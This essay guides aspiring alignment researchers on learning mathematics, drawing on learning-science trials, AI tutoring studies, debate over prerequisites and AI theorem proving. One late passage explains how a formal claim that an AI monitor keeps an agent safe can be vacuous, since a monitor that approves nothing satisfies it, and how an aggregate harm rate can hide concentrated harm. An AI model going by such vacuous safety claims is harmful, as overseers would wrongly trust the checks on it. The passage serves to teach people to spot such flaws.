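A person may find a video or chapter clear and still be unable to solve a problem on the topic, or may solve one that evening and forget the method within a month. For example, a viewer of Sanderson's lesson on eigenvectors may follow every step for the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). If they can then work out without help that the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (2, 3) has eigenvalues 5 and 2, they can solve such a problem now. They will only know whether they have kept the skill if they try another matrix some weeks later.

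Researchers measure learning by asking students how much they learned, testing them straight away, or testing them again after a delay. A way of studying can produce good results on one measure and poor results on another.

### Feeling that one has learned

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active classes, in which students work on problems, in introductory physics at Harvard. *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (Reuell, 2019) describes one such course. After 11 weeks of ordinary teaching, the researchers randomly assigned half the students to an active class and half to a polished lecture on the same material. The groups swapped for a later class. After each class, students rated how much they had learned and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. They scored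 higher after the active class but felt they had learned more from the lecture.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. The experiment covered only a few classes and tested students right after them, so it didn't measure what they remembered later. Not all students make this mistake. In a similar trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt that they learned more from the active sessions, possibly because they had more experience judging their own learning. Adults with degrees may also judge their learning better than first-year students do, but trying a problem is still a better way to check what they have learned than relying on a feeling.

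### Watching or practising

In *Practice with feedback versus lecture*, Asher, Sana and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments on short statistics lessons. People learned at least 15 per cent faster when they only practised, with feedback on their answers, than when the lesson included a lecture.

An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Students Can Learn More Efficiently When Lectures Are Replaced with Practice Opportunities*, describes an experiment with 132 adults, whose average age was about 42. The researchers randomly assigned them to an 11-minute video about averages, 20 practice questions with answers, both, or neither. After a five-minute break, everyone took a test. Practice alone raised scores by 19 percentage points compared with no instruction. Scores after practice alone were 5 points higher than after the video alone and 8 points lower than after both, but neither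 difference was statistically significant. With about 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences of these sizes.

People who had both the video and the practice scored 13 points higher than those who had only the video, but felt no better prepared. Only 12 per cent of all participants thought practice alone would have been the best preparation.

*To Honor or Dishonor Student Choices* (Gold, Asher and Carvalho, 2025) used the same lesson with 130 people. Practice alone took about 66 per cent less time than the combination, with no significant difference in test scores. Because of a programming error, everyone who practised saw the same questions again in the final test, which makes this result less convincing.

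These experiments don't justify skipping explanations altogether. Asher and colleagues found that less confident students could lose interest when they had to solve problems without instruction first. A compromise is to try a question or two before watching the video. Two experiments in subjects other than mathematics support this. In a 2017 experiment that Asher and colleagues cite, students who answered questions before a recorded history lecture scored a standard deviation higher on a test at the end of the session. *DIY productive failure* reports that attempting problems before instruction also improved performance in a large university biology course, even though the comparison group already had active teaching.

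### Worked examples and solving from memory

Retrieval practice means recalling material instead of rereading it. Its benefits are well established in other subjects, with an average advantage of about half a standard deviation over restudying. There is much less evidence in mathematics. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found only seven studies that compared the two. The average advantage of retrieval practice was 0.18 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

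One likely reason is that a new mathematical method has several steps that a learner must keep in mind at once. *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving a/b = c for a. A beginner has to think about each symbol and operation, while an experienced student sees a single familiar step. A worked example shows the beginner how the steps fit together without having to search for them. Their review of practice tests in schools found gains of 0.22 to 0.46 standard deviations over classes with no practice tests, depending on the design. The gains seemed smaller for complex material, although this analysis was exploratory.

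Murray and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Lisa Fazio in which students who followed worked examples did better on an immediate test, while those who had to recall the procedure did better on a delayed one. In *Retrieval practice may not benefit mathematical word-problem solving* (2023), Huang, Zheng and colleagues are more doubtful that recall helps with this kind of skill at all.

A beginner can reasonably start each new method with one or two worked examples. Once the steps make sense, the learner should solve a different problem without looking at the examples. Copying an example's layout with new numbers does not show whether the learner can remember the method, even though it feels like practice.

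### Returning after a delay

The evidence for spreading practice over several sessions is stronger. Across 27 mathematics studies, Murray and colleagues found that students who spaced their practice scored an average of 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who did the same practice in one session. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who spaced their practice would outscore about 61 per cent of those who did not. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, also found a moderate benefit in classrooms across several subjects.

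Lyle, Bego and colleagues (2022), in *Spaced Retrieval Practice Imposes Desirable Difficulty in Calculus Learning*, tested spaced practice in a university course for engineers. For each of 24 skills, such as using the chain rule, they picked a question from the course software's library, and the software generated three versions of it. Each student answered all three versions on a single quiz for half the skills, and one version on each of three quizzes two weeks apart for the other half. Students got 78 per cent of the spaced quiz questions right and 81 per cent of the others, but on a test at the end of the semester they got 77 per cent right for the spaced skills and 71 per cent for the others.

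That test used the same questions with different numbers, so it measured whether students remembered a method, not whether they could adapt it. Students had also practised the spaced skills four weeks more recently, which may explain part of the gain. The benefit also varies between subjects. Hendrick (2026), in *The Monthly Dispatch*, describes a study of nine university courses, including this one, and most showed no significant gain when considered individually.

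Spacing out practice may do little to help people solve new kinds of problem. In *Improving STEM K-12 Learning Using Optimal Spaced Retrieval*, Carvalho, Cao and colleagues studied 1,050 school students and found that spacing mainly helped them remember material they had practised repeatedly. Someone who returns to the same five flashcards on singular value decomposition will probably remember the definition, but may not notice when the decomposition would help with a research problem.

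### Mixing different kinds of problem

Textbooks usually put problems of one kind together, so students know which method to use before they read the question. Interleaved practice mixes them. Consider these two problems:

- Find the point closest to (4, 2) on the line through the origin and (1, 1).
- Find the coordinates of (4, 2) in the basis (1, 1) and (1, 0).

Finding the point closest to (4, 2) on the line through the origin and (1, 1) calls for projection. The dot product of (4, 2) and (1, 1) is 6, and dividing by (1, 1) · (1, 1) = 2 gives 3, so the closest point is (3, 3). The coordinates of (4, 2) in the basis (1, 1), (1, 0) are both 2, because 2(1, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (4, 2). A student who has just done ten projections may use the projection formula here too and get 3 for the first coordinate, which is wrong because the basis vectors are not perpendicular. Students who meet the two problems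 side by side have to notice that they need different methods.

The best-known trial involved 787 pupils in 54 mathematics classes in Florida. Douglas Rohrer's team randomly assigned whole classes to about four months of practice that either mostly mixed different kinds of problem or mostly grouped problems of the same kind. Both groups did the same problems and had a review. On an unannounced test a month later, pupils with mixed practice scored 61 per cent and the others 38 per cent, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. IES, the US government's education research institute, summarises the trial in *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*.

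*Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026), a larger attempt to repeat this result, reports preliminary results for 813 pupils in 15 schools across eight districts. Four weeks after practice ended, the advantage of interleaved practice was only 0.18 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. The Florida figure therefore probably overstates what most learners can expect.

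*Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (Samani and Pan, 2021) is the closest evidence to technical self-study. Two lecture sections of a university course, with 350 students in all, each did four weeks of homework grouped by topic and four weeks of homework that mixed topics, in opposite orders. Students then took surprise tests with harder problems, most of which combined two topics. They averaged 54 per cent on one test and 47 per cent on the other after mixed homework, compared with 43 and 27 per cent after grouped homework. On the homework itself, though, students got fewer mixed problems right and were less likely to say they had learned well from them.

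### What happened when students used AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 tutors with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints without giving away the answer, and a third had no AI. The trial ran in about 50 classes at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

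During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the guarded one than without AI. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had access. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that users of the guarded tutor did about as well as students without AI. The hints therefore avoided most of the harm, but the higher practice grades did not lead to better test results.

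Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, much like the students in the Harvard lectures.

Gregory Kestin, one of Deslauriers's co-authors, had much better results with an AI tutor at Harvard. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes the trial, which ran in autumn 2023 with fewer than 200 students and used ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned students to learn a topic, either surface tension or fluid flow, in an active class or with the tutor in their rooms, then swapped the groups the next week for the other topic. Students took short tests before and after each lesson, and learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in the class, in less time.

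Kestin's team gave the tutor correct solutions to every problem and told it to keep its answers short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try each step first. The sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom, so they provide little evidence of how people would use such a tutor on their own. The tests came immediately after the lessons. Kestin, who developed the tutor, said it seemed to help with basic homework problems but not advanced ones.

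Kestin compared an AI lesson on a new topic with a class on the same topic, while Bastani and colleagues compared practice with AI to practice without it, so the two trials do not contradict each other. AI can plausibly explain new material well and still harm learning when it solves the practice problems.

Two other trials support carefully limited help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent and those without help by under 2 per cent. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a May and June 2025 trial of LearnLM, a newer tutoring model from Google, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. After correcting their mistakes with LearnLM, students succeeded on 66 per cent of problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per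 cent after help from a human tutor and 56 per cent after fixed hints. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it was sent, although about three quarters needed little or no editing.

Trials take so long to run and publish that most of this evidence concerns old models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review from May 2026, still compared studies of ChatGPT-3.5 with studies of ChatGPT-4, and found no significant difference in learning. Current models make far fewer mathematical mistakes, so their explanations should be more reliable. But a model that can solve every exercise makes it easier to avoid practising, so there is little reason to think that better models have removed the problem Bastani and colleagues found.

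### Having passed a course and having the skill

Samuel Deng designed a Columbia course on mathematics for machine learning because many students entered advanced courses without the foundations, even after passing the prerequisites. In his 2024 rationale, he explains that students had taken the prerequisites in different departments, where teachers might barely mention singular value decomposition or spend more time on line integrals than on optimisation. Many also had little practice in reading and writing proofs. Deng had enrolled in machine learning as an undergraduate without having studied probability, and did not recognise the symbol for an expectation on the first problem set.

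This is an instructor's experience, and he gives no figures. But it fits the experiments, because passing a course shows at most that someone could solve certain problems at the end of a semester, perhaps years ago.

A self-test gives more current information. The University of Edinburgh's *Maths background for MLPR*, written for a machine learning course, tells students that they don't have to be able to answer every question in its self-test, but that the answers should make perfect sense. They must also be able to do later exercises without looking at the answers. The guide contains several exercises that work well as a short test in themselves:

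| Problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| Solve y = 3 + ln(x³z) for x | x = (exp(y − 3)/z)^(1/3) |
| Find the expectation of x + x², where x has mean μ and variance σ² | μ + σ² + μ² |
| Differentiate xy² with respect to θ, where x = cos θ and y = sin θ | 2 sin θ cos² θ − sin³ θ |

Learners should write down their own answers before looking at the ones provided. Someone who cannot follow a provided answer needs to study the topic. Someone who can follow it but could not produce it needs practice more than another explanation, and someone who got it right can move on. Repeating the test with new problems a few weeks later shows which skills have lasted.

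### Applying this to people who study alone

None of these trials included people preparing for alignment research. The adults in the experiments by Asher, Gold and their colleagues are the closest match, but they were paid to spend about half an hour on elementary statistics, while a person working through Strang's course alone has to keep going for months.

The trials may understate how much motivation matters. Lyle and colleagues analysed only the 180 of 235 students who finished every quiz and the final test, and Samani and Pan excluded students who did not complete their homework. If a harder way of practising makes more people give up, results like these would not show it. Deadlines and grades help keep students going in a course. People studying alone can partly replace them by meeting another learner every week or by choosing easier problems when they start to avoid practising.

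Most of the tests asked for calculations or short answers, so they are more relevant to using mathematics than to deriving or proving results. Mixing topics probably carries over best to research, because a researcher rarely knows in advance which method a problem needs. None of the trials examined feedback on whole arguments, which someone learning to write proofs also needs.

### A routine for each topic

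The following routine combines these findings. Some steps have more evidence behind them than others, and none of the trials tested the whole sequence.

1. Spend five or ten minutes on a problem before watching the video or reading the chapter. A trial with a history lecture supports this, but the evidence for mathematics is indirect.
2. Watch or read the explanation, study a worked example, then put both away and solve a new problem from memory. Trials clearly support adding practice to a video. They are less clear about when a beginner should switch from examples to recall.
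3. In later sessions, mix new problems with ones from earlier topics, and choose the method before starting to calculate. School and university trials support this, although the size of the benefit varies widely.
4. Return to the topic after two weeks and again after four, with different numbers or a different setting. The calculus trial used this schedule, and many other studies support some form of spacing.
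5. Ask an AI model for help only after a written attempt. Ask first whether the attempt is correct, then for a hint about the first wrong step, and for a full solution only if the hint fails. The Turkish trial supports hints over unrestricted access, but not the exact order of these requests.

For the last step, a learner can copy part of Kestin's design by giving the model the textbook's solution and telling it to reveal one step at a time. Someone studying alone can still ask for the rest of the answer. If they do, they should solve a similar problem without AI the next day before counting the topic as learned.

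## The case against studying too much mathematics first

Some AI safety researchers think that newcomers study too much mathematics before they try any research. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experimental work leaves most of a standard mathematics course unused.
2. Researchers can learn what they are missing when a project calls for it.
3. Time spent on mathematics comes out of time for experiments, which teach more per hour.
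4. Newcomers should therefore learn the minimum and start doing research.

In an online comment, a safety researcher who works with language models wrote that they almost never use 90 per cent of the linear algebra they learned. The small part they consider indispensable consists of a very good feel for the dot product, the ability to compute many dot products at once, and the fact that matrix multiplication is associative, meaning (AB)C = A(BC). They have taught people to multiply matrices in an hour or two. The mathematics they use most often is basic statistics, expectations and variances, the chain rule, KL divergence and some intuition about high-dimensional spaces.

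Even this short list has practical uses. Multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix takes about 2mnp arithmetic operations. In GPT-2 Small, applying an attention head's value matrix and then its output matrix therefore takes a sixth of the arithmetic needed to apply their product. The result is the same because matrix multiplication is associative.

Another researcher added topics they had used several times in the past month, including linear regression, bell curves in several dimensions, methods for reducing variance, and the rule that halving an error bar takes four times as much data. Hardly any of this comes from the later chapters of a linear algebra textbook.

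The interpretability guide that contains the happiness-steering exercise, last revised in September 2025, is for readers who already know some Python and introductory machine learning. It allows them at most a month for the basics, during which they code a small transformer and learn a few core techniques. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each before moving on to longer ones. The reasoning is that learners find out which gaps in their knowledge matter by working on projects, and have no way to tell if they spend months reading before they write any code.

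### How much of a course goes unused

The 90 per cent figure is one person's impression, and the researcher acknowledges that their own courses may have been poor. The figure also depends on the kind of research. In the same comment, the researcher makes an exception for singular learning theory and acknowledges that change of basis helps with some interpretability work. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on rank, orthogonal matrices and singular value decomposition, so they use more of the course than someone who mainly trains and tests models.

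One reply suggested that a person who rarely uses eigenvectors and eigenvalues may be held back by not understanding them well. The replier uses them mostly at the whiteboard, so counting function calls in a program would miss most of that use.

The rotated bowl from the discussion of optimisation shows how this can happen. Its Hessian has rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). Someone who looks only at the curvature along each axis, 50.5, would conclude that gradient descent is stable for any learning rate below 2/50.5 ≈ 0.04, and might choose 0.03. But the largest eigenvalue is 100, so the true limit is 0.02. At 0.03, each step multiplies the error in the steepest direction by 1 − 0.03 × 100 = −2, and training diverges. They would probably lower the rate until training worked, and would not list eigenvalues as something they had needed.

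People who report how often they use a tool can't count the times they missed a chance to use it. Another commenter, whose strengths are in engineering, said that limited mathematics had not held them back much, but that with more of it they might know what they were missing. The example doesn't show that such losses are common, though. Experimenters can quickly try a few learning rates, and many do good work that way.

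*The Value of Foundational Math Knowledge in Machine Learning* sets a much higher minimum for serious work, including calculus in one and several variables and linear algebra up to eigenvectors and matrix factorisations. Its writer has ties to Math Academy, a company that sells mathematics courses, and so has an interest in making the list long. The two sides agree about the calculus needed for gradient descent. They disagree mainly about the second half of linear algebra, and whether a learner needs that depends on whether they want to study a model's weights or only its outputs.

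### Whether the missing mathematics can wait

Some topics are easy to learn during a project. A person who knows logarithms and expectations can learn what KL divergence is in an evening.

A tool is harder to look up if you have never heard of it. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts. An evaluator who tests 10,000 random prompts will see one failure on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If the evaluator knows that failures occur only on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total, they can test 1,000 prompts of that kind, find failures on about 10 per cent, and multiply by 0.001 to get the overall rate. The standard error is then about 10 per cent of the true rate, compared with about 100 per cent for the 10,000 random prompts. This is importance sampling in a simple form, and it is one of the variance-reduction methods on the second researcher's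 list. An evaluator who did not know such methods existed would have no reason to search for one, because the obvious remedy is to test many more random prompts.

This objection is weaker than it used to be, because a learner can now describe a problem to an AI system and ask which tools might help. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to a large release of AI proofs, Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. The AI used it in its solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. A system that can do this can surely suggest importance sampling to an evaluator, but the evaluator still has to realise that there might be a better solution than using more computing time.

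Long chains of prerequisites are a more lasting difficulty, because learning on demand works badly when the missing topic is five steps from what a person knows instead of one. For example, following the proof of Watanabe's free-energy formula requires understanding the change of variables that Hironaka showed to exist. That requires algebraic geometry, which relies on abstract algebra, and no one can learn all this in the middle of a two-week project.

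### Whether experiments teach more per hour

None of the trials of mathematics teaching described earlier compared an hour of study with an hour of research, so this part of the argument rests on experience. The interpretability guide gives a plausible reason to favor research: a person can test an idea about a small model in minutes and find out that it was wrong. The guide also calls interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, partly because of these short feedback loops, so its advice may not apply to slower kinds of work.

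People also draw false conclusions from experiments they cannot interpret. A beginner who tests linear probes only on the prompts used to train them may run ten experiments and get ten perfect scores. Such scores are almost guaranteed when there are far fewer prompts than dimensions, and the beginner would learn more from an hour spent studying why than from all ten experiments.

The time that study takes away from projects is easier to estimate. If a short project takes three eight-hour days, the 80 hours suggested earlier for learning to use linear algebra would be enough for a little over three projects, and the 150 hours for Strang's full course would be enough for about six. Giving up three projects seems reasonable for someone who has never multiplied matrices and wants to do interpretability, but giving up six seems too much when half of the lectures cover material they will not use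 soon.

A theorist who studies more mathematics first may not be giving up any experiments. The alternative to another textbook is to attempt a problem, and feedback from a failed proof can take days. This is the main reason advice from experimenters does not carry over directly to work in learning theory or the theory of agents.

### A theorist's case for studying widely

A researcher on the theory of agency gives very different advice in a long study guide for people who want to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands. The guide recommends courses in convex optimisation, probability, information theory, game theory, biology, economics and many other subjects. When a reader asked how long this takes, the researcher said that most of it had taken five or six years, starting from high-school level. The researcher doubted that anyone could cut more than a year or two from that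 without much better study material, but later agreed that some people might go twice as fast outside a university.

The theorist argues that if the obviously relevant tools were enough, someone would have solved the problem already. The missing idea therefore probably comes from a field that doesn't look relevant, and a researcher who knows many fields is more likely to find it. The theorist suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on one of them. They also report using linear algebra the day before writing to turn a question about abstraction into an eigenvector problem.

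Yet much of the guide's advice overlaps with the case for starting early. It recommends breadth over depth, because a first pass through a subject shows a person what questions it covers and what to look up later. In the terms used here, this means reaching the first level, recognition, in many subjects. The theorist also advises skipping many prerequisites, including introductory courses in analysis and abstract algebra, because later courses review the useful parts, and says that nobody needs to study the whole list.

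The five or six years include a year or two of high school and an undergraduate education, so they are not an added delay before research. The guide is also for people who already handle a heavy course load easily. Someone with a science degree who wants to run evaluations does not need to finish everything in it first.

The theorist observes that alignment researchers recommend very different paths into the field, usually the ones they took themselves. This is a good reason to give all the advice above less weight. An experimenter who needed little mathematics and a theorist who used a lot can both describe their own experience accurately and still be wrong about what someone else needs.

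### Long lists and the disagreement behind them

An older complaint about prerequisites is that they discourage people. One reader of a prerequisite list covering logic, set theory and computability worried that able people without the time to learn it all would conclude they could never contribute. The reader pointed out that farmers bred better animals long before anyone understood heredity, and expected the key idea in alignment to fit in a few plain sentences.

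One person who replied accepted the history but not the conclusion. Breeders could produce useful animals without knowing why their methods worked, but they could not guarantee that the animals would be free of unwanted traits. The replier saw the same danger in neural networks. As an example, they recalled that researchers had broken several of one conference's proposed defences against misleading inputs before the conference opened. None of those defences had come with a proof. On this view, researchers need mathematics to find flaws that testing has not yet triggered. The reader then conceded that checking an insight may take a lot of mathematics even if finding it took little.

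A third participant offered a more useful standard than a long list of topics or no list at all. They thought that safety researchers do not need many areas of mathematics but should become fluent in at least one, meaning that they can work from intuition and turn it into a rigorous argument when necessary.

The Computing Research Association has the same worry about university courses, but neither it nor the reader measured how many people long lists deter. That is a factual question, as are how often eigenvectors would have helped an experimenter and how quickly people learn a topic in the middle of a project. Learners can partly answer the last question for themselves in a few weeks.

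People also disagree about which alignment work matters. Some believe that safety methods must work on the first AI system able to improve itself, and that experiments on weaker systems cannot show that they will. If they are right, theory and the mathematics behind it deserve more effort. The researcher with the 90 per cent estimate mentions this view but declines to debate it. A newcomer who accepts it has a reason to study more mathematics, even if the claims about how much mathematics experimenters use are all true.

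### What changes when AI systems prove theorems

The advice above was written before AI systems could solve famous open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal models.

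Proofs have also become cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. On average, a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000. The model had attempted about 4,000 major problems. A typical lemma in an alignment paper is far easier than these, so a theorist can now reasonably hand many proofs to an AI system. This makes the fourth level, being able to prove new results alone, less valuable.

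People still need to decide what to prove. Of the 372 results, 42 per cent came with a complete certificate in Lean, the proof-checking language. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people wanted. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed the latter for the release.

For safety claims, the gap between the two can be large. Suppose a developer wants to show that a monitor makes an AI agent safe, and writes the claim as

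for every action a, if the monitor approves a, then a is safe

A monitor that approves nothing satisfies this, because the condition never applies. An AI system could prove it in one line and Lean would accept the proof, but the agent would be useless. Similarly, the claim that a model gives harmful answers to at most 1 per cent of prompts could be true of a model that gives a harmful answer to every question about one medicine, if those questions make up 1 per cent of the total. To notice either problem, a person has to read a definition closely and look for an unwanted example that fits it. Mathematics courses teach this skill, although they seldom test it separately from writing proofs.

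How people will acquire the skill is less clear. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields medallists describe solving problems as a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. They write that years of training have traditionally also developed the ability to form new questions, and that they often set students problems mainly to build skills. A learner who has AI solve every exercise would get the answers without that training, much as the pupils in the Turkish trial did. The medallists know how mathematicians have learned until now, but they do not show that future researchers must write as many proofs as earlier ones did.

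Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects mathematical understanding to change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he notes that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks groups of people may have to interpret what AI systems produce. If so, theorists will spend more time reading and questioning proofs and less time constructing them.

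On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, about her first evening with an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had spent much of her career trying to prove. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof guaranteed, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. AI did the searching, but she needed to know the subject to see that this was the right question to ask. She also imagined a future that would be heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

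Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives another reason to keep learning. He expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could use them to do new things, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI as well. Many people may be content to do so. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on mathematics and AI, describes how AI's ability to translate proofs into formal languages is changing mathematics. AI systems may also become good at judging whether a translation is faithful. In alignment, though, the claim may be about the same system that translates it, or a closely related one, so people have more reason to check the formal statement themselves than they would in pure mathematics.

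In parts of agent foundations, someone still has to propose precise definitions before AI can help by proving theorems. One contributor to the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes the work as a "mathematico-introspective investigation of core theory of mind".

A theory learner can probably skip many long technical proofs that a student would have worked through in 2020. It is still worth writing short proofs, which show what each assumption does, and practicing breaking definitions. The change is smaller for experimenters. AI can give them derivations on request, which supports learning mathematics when a project calls for it, but it can also write code for them, so it reduces the work of both mathematics and coding. They still need enough statistics and geometry to notice when a clean result means nothing.

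### Deciding when to stop

A learner can replace the general argument with a test on one piece of research:

1. Choose a recent paper in the strand you want to join, and set a date on which you will start a project of your own.
2. Try to follow its main result, and write down every point at which you get stuck.
3. Study only those points, and only to the level that the paper requires.
4. Read the paper again. Work a small example by hand, and predict how the result would change if one assumption failed.
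5. Start the project on the date you set, even if some items remain.

The list should separate three kinds of difficulty. An unfamiliar word may take ten minutes to look up, and an unfamiliar method may take a day or two of exercises. If an item leads to another unknown subject, and that one to a third, the learner should either take a proper course or choose a different paper.

Once most items take less than an hour to clear with a textbook or an AI system, it is a good time to stop, because further preparation will save little time later. Someone who clears none of them in a week either started with too hard a paper or needs a first course after all. Nobody has tested this procedure in a trial, but trying it takes only a few evenings. People applying to a programme that selects for mathematics, such as Iliad's, have a separate reason to study more than their first project needs.

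### An interpretability learner

Take a programmer who studied linear algebra ten years ago and has since forgotten much of it. She chooses the paper by Gurnee and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines, and sets a date four weeks away. A first reading produces this list:

| Where she got stuck | What to study | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation | PCA | 6 hours |
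| A probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 | Linear regression | 2 hours |
| A head's matrices rotate one set of vectors to match another | Matrices as maps, cosine similarity | 3 hours |
| The word "manifold" | A short definition | 10 minutes |

This comes to about 11 hours, close to the eight hours of material that ARENA sends its participants. Determinants, row reduction and Jordan form do not appear, so she does not study them.

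To check that she understands PCA, she works through four activations that lie on a circle: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is zero, and their covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the variance is the same in every direction, and any direction can be the first component. If a program returns (1, 0), the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) both get a score of 0 and look identical. She now knows not to treat the first component as "the feature" when the next one has an equally large eigenvalue. She would not have expected to need eigenvalues for this.

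Her project is to test whether a small open model places the days of the week on a circle. Before running anything, she predicts two components of roughly equal size. If one turns out to be much larger, an evenly spaced circle is the wrong description. She can say in advance what would prove her wrong, so she is ready to start.

### A theory learner

Now suppose a mathematics graduate who can write proofs wants to study how training should combine many people's preferences. Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, lists suitable papers on topics from voting theory to debate between AI systems. The graduate chooses *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) and gives himself eight weeks.

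He can work out for himself why an ordinary reward model may not be enough. Suppose three equal groups of people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of two thirds means a difference in reward of ln 2, so

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08

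But the terms on the left cancel to 0, so no rewards can reproduce these preferences.

The alternative is to treat training as a game in which two policies each give an answer, and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. He gets stuck on why a best policy for this game should exist, and finds he needs the minimax theorem. The theorem applies to finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both may choose at random. In such a game, the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold them. He spends about 20 hours on the relevant chapters of Karlin and Peres, which is also on Kosoy's list.

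The rest of the proof follows quickly from the theorem. Let v be the probability of winning that the first player can guarantee. Swapping the players turns v into 1 − v, and the two must be equal because the game treats both players alike, so v = 1/2. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against any other. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

He tests himself on a less symmetric case. If 90 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 70 per cent prefer C to A, the best policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Against a policy that always answers A, it wins with probability

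(1/7) × 0.5 + (2/7) × 0.1 + (4/7) × 0.7 = 0.5

and the same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C.

Next he drops the assumption that there are finitely many possible answers. In a game where each player names a whole number and the larger number wins, no policy, even a random one, can guarantee winning half the time, because the other player can name a number large enough to beat it almost every time. A language model with a maximum answer length can give only finitely many answers, so the theorem applies to it. He therefore crosses the functional analysis needed for infinite games off his list for now.

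A student can now ask an AI system to prove that a training method reaches the best policy, as judged by people comparing answers, and have Lean check the proof. The theorem would still be true if people preferred flattering answers to accurate ones, so before calling it a safety result, the student has to decide whether winning those comparisons is the property he wanted.
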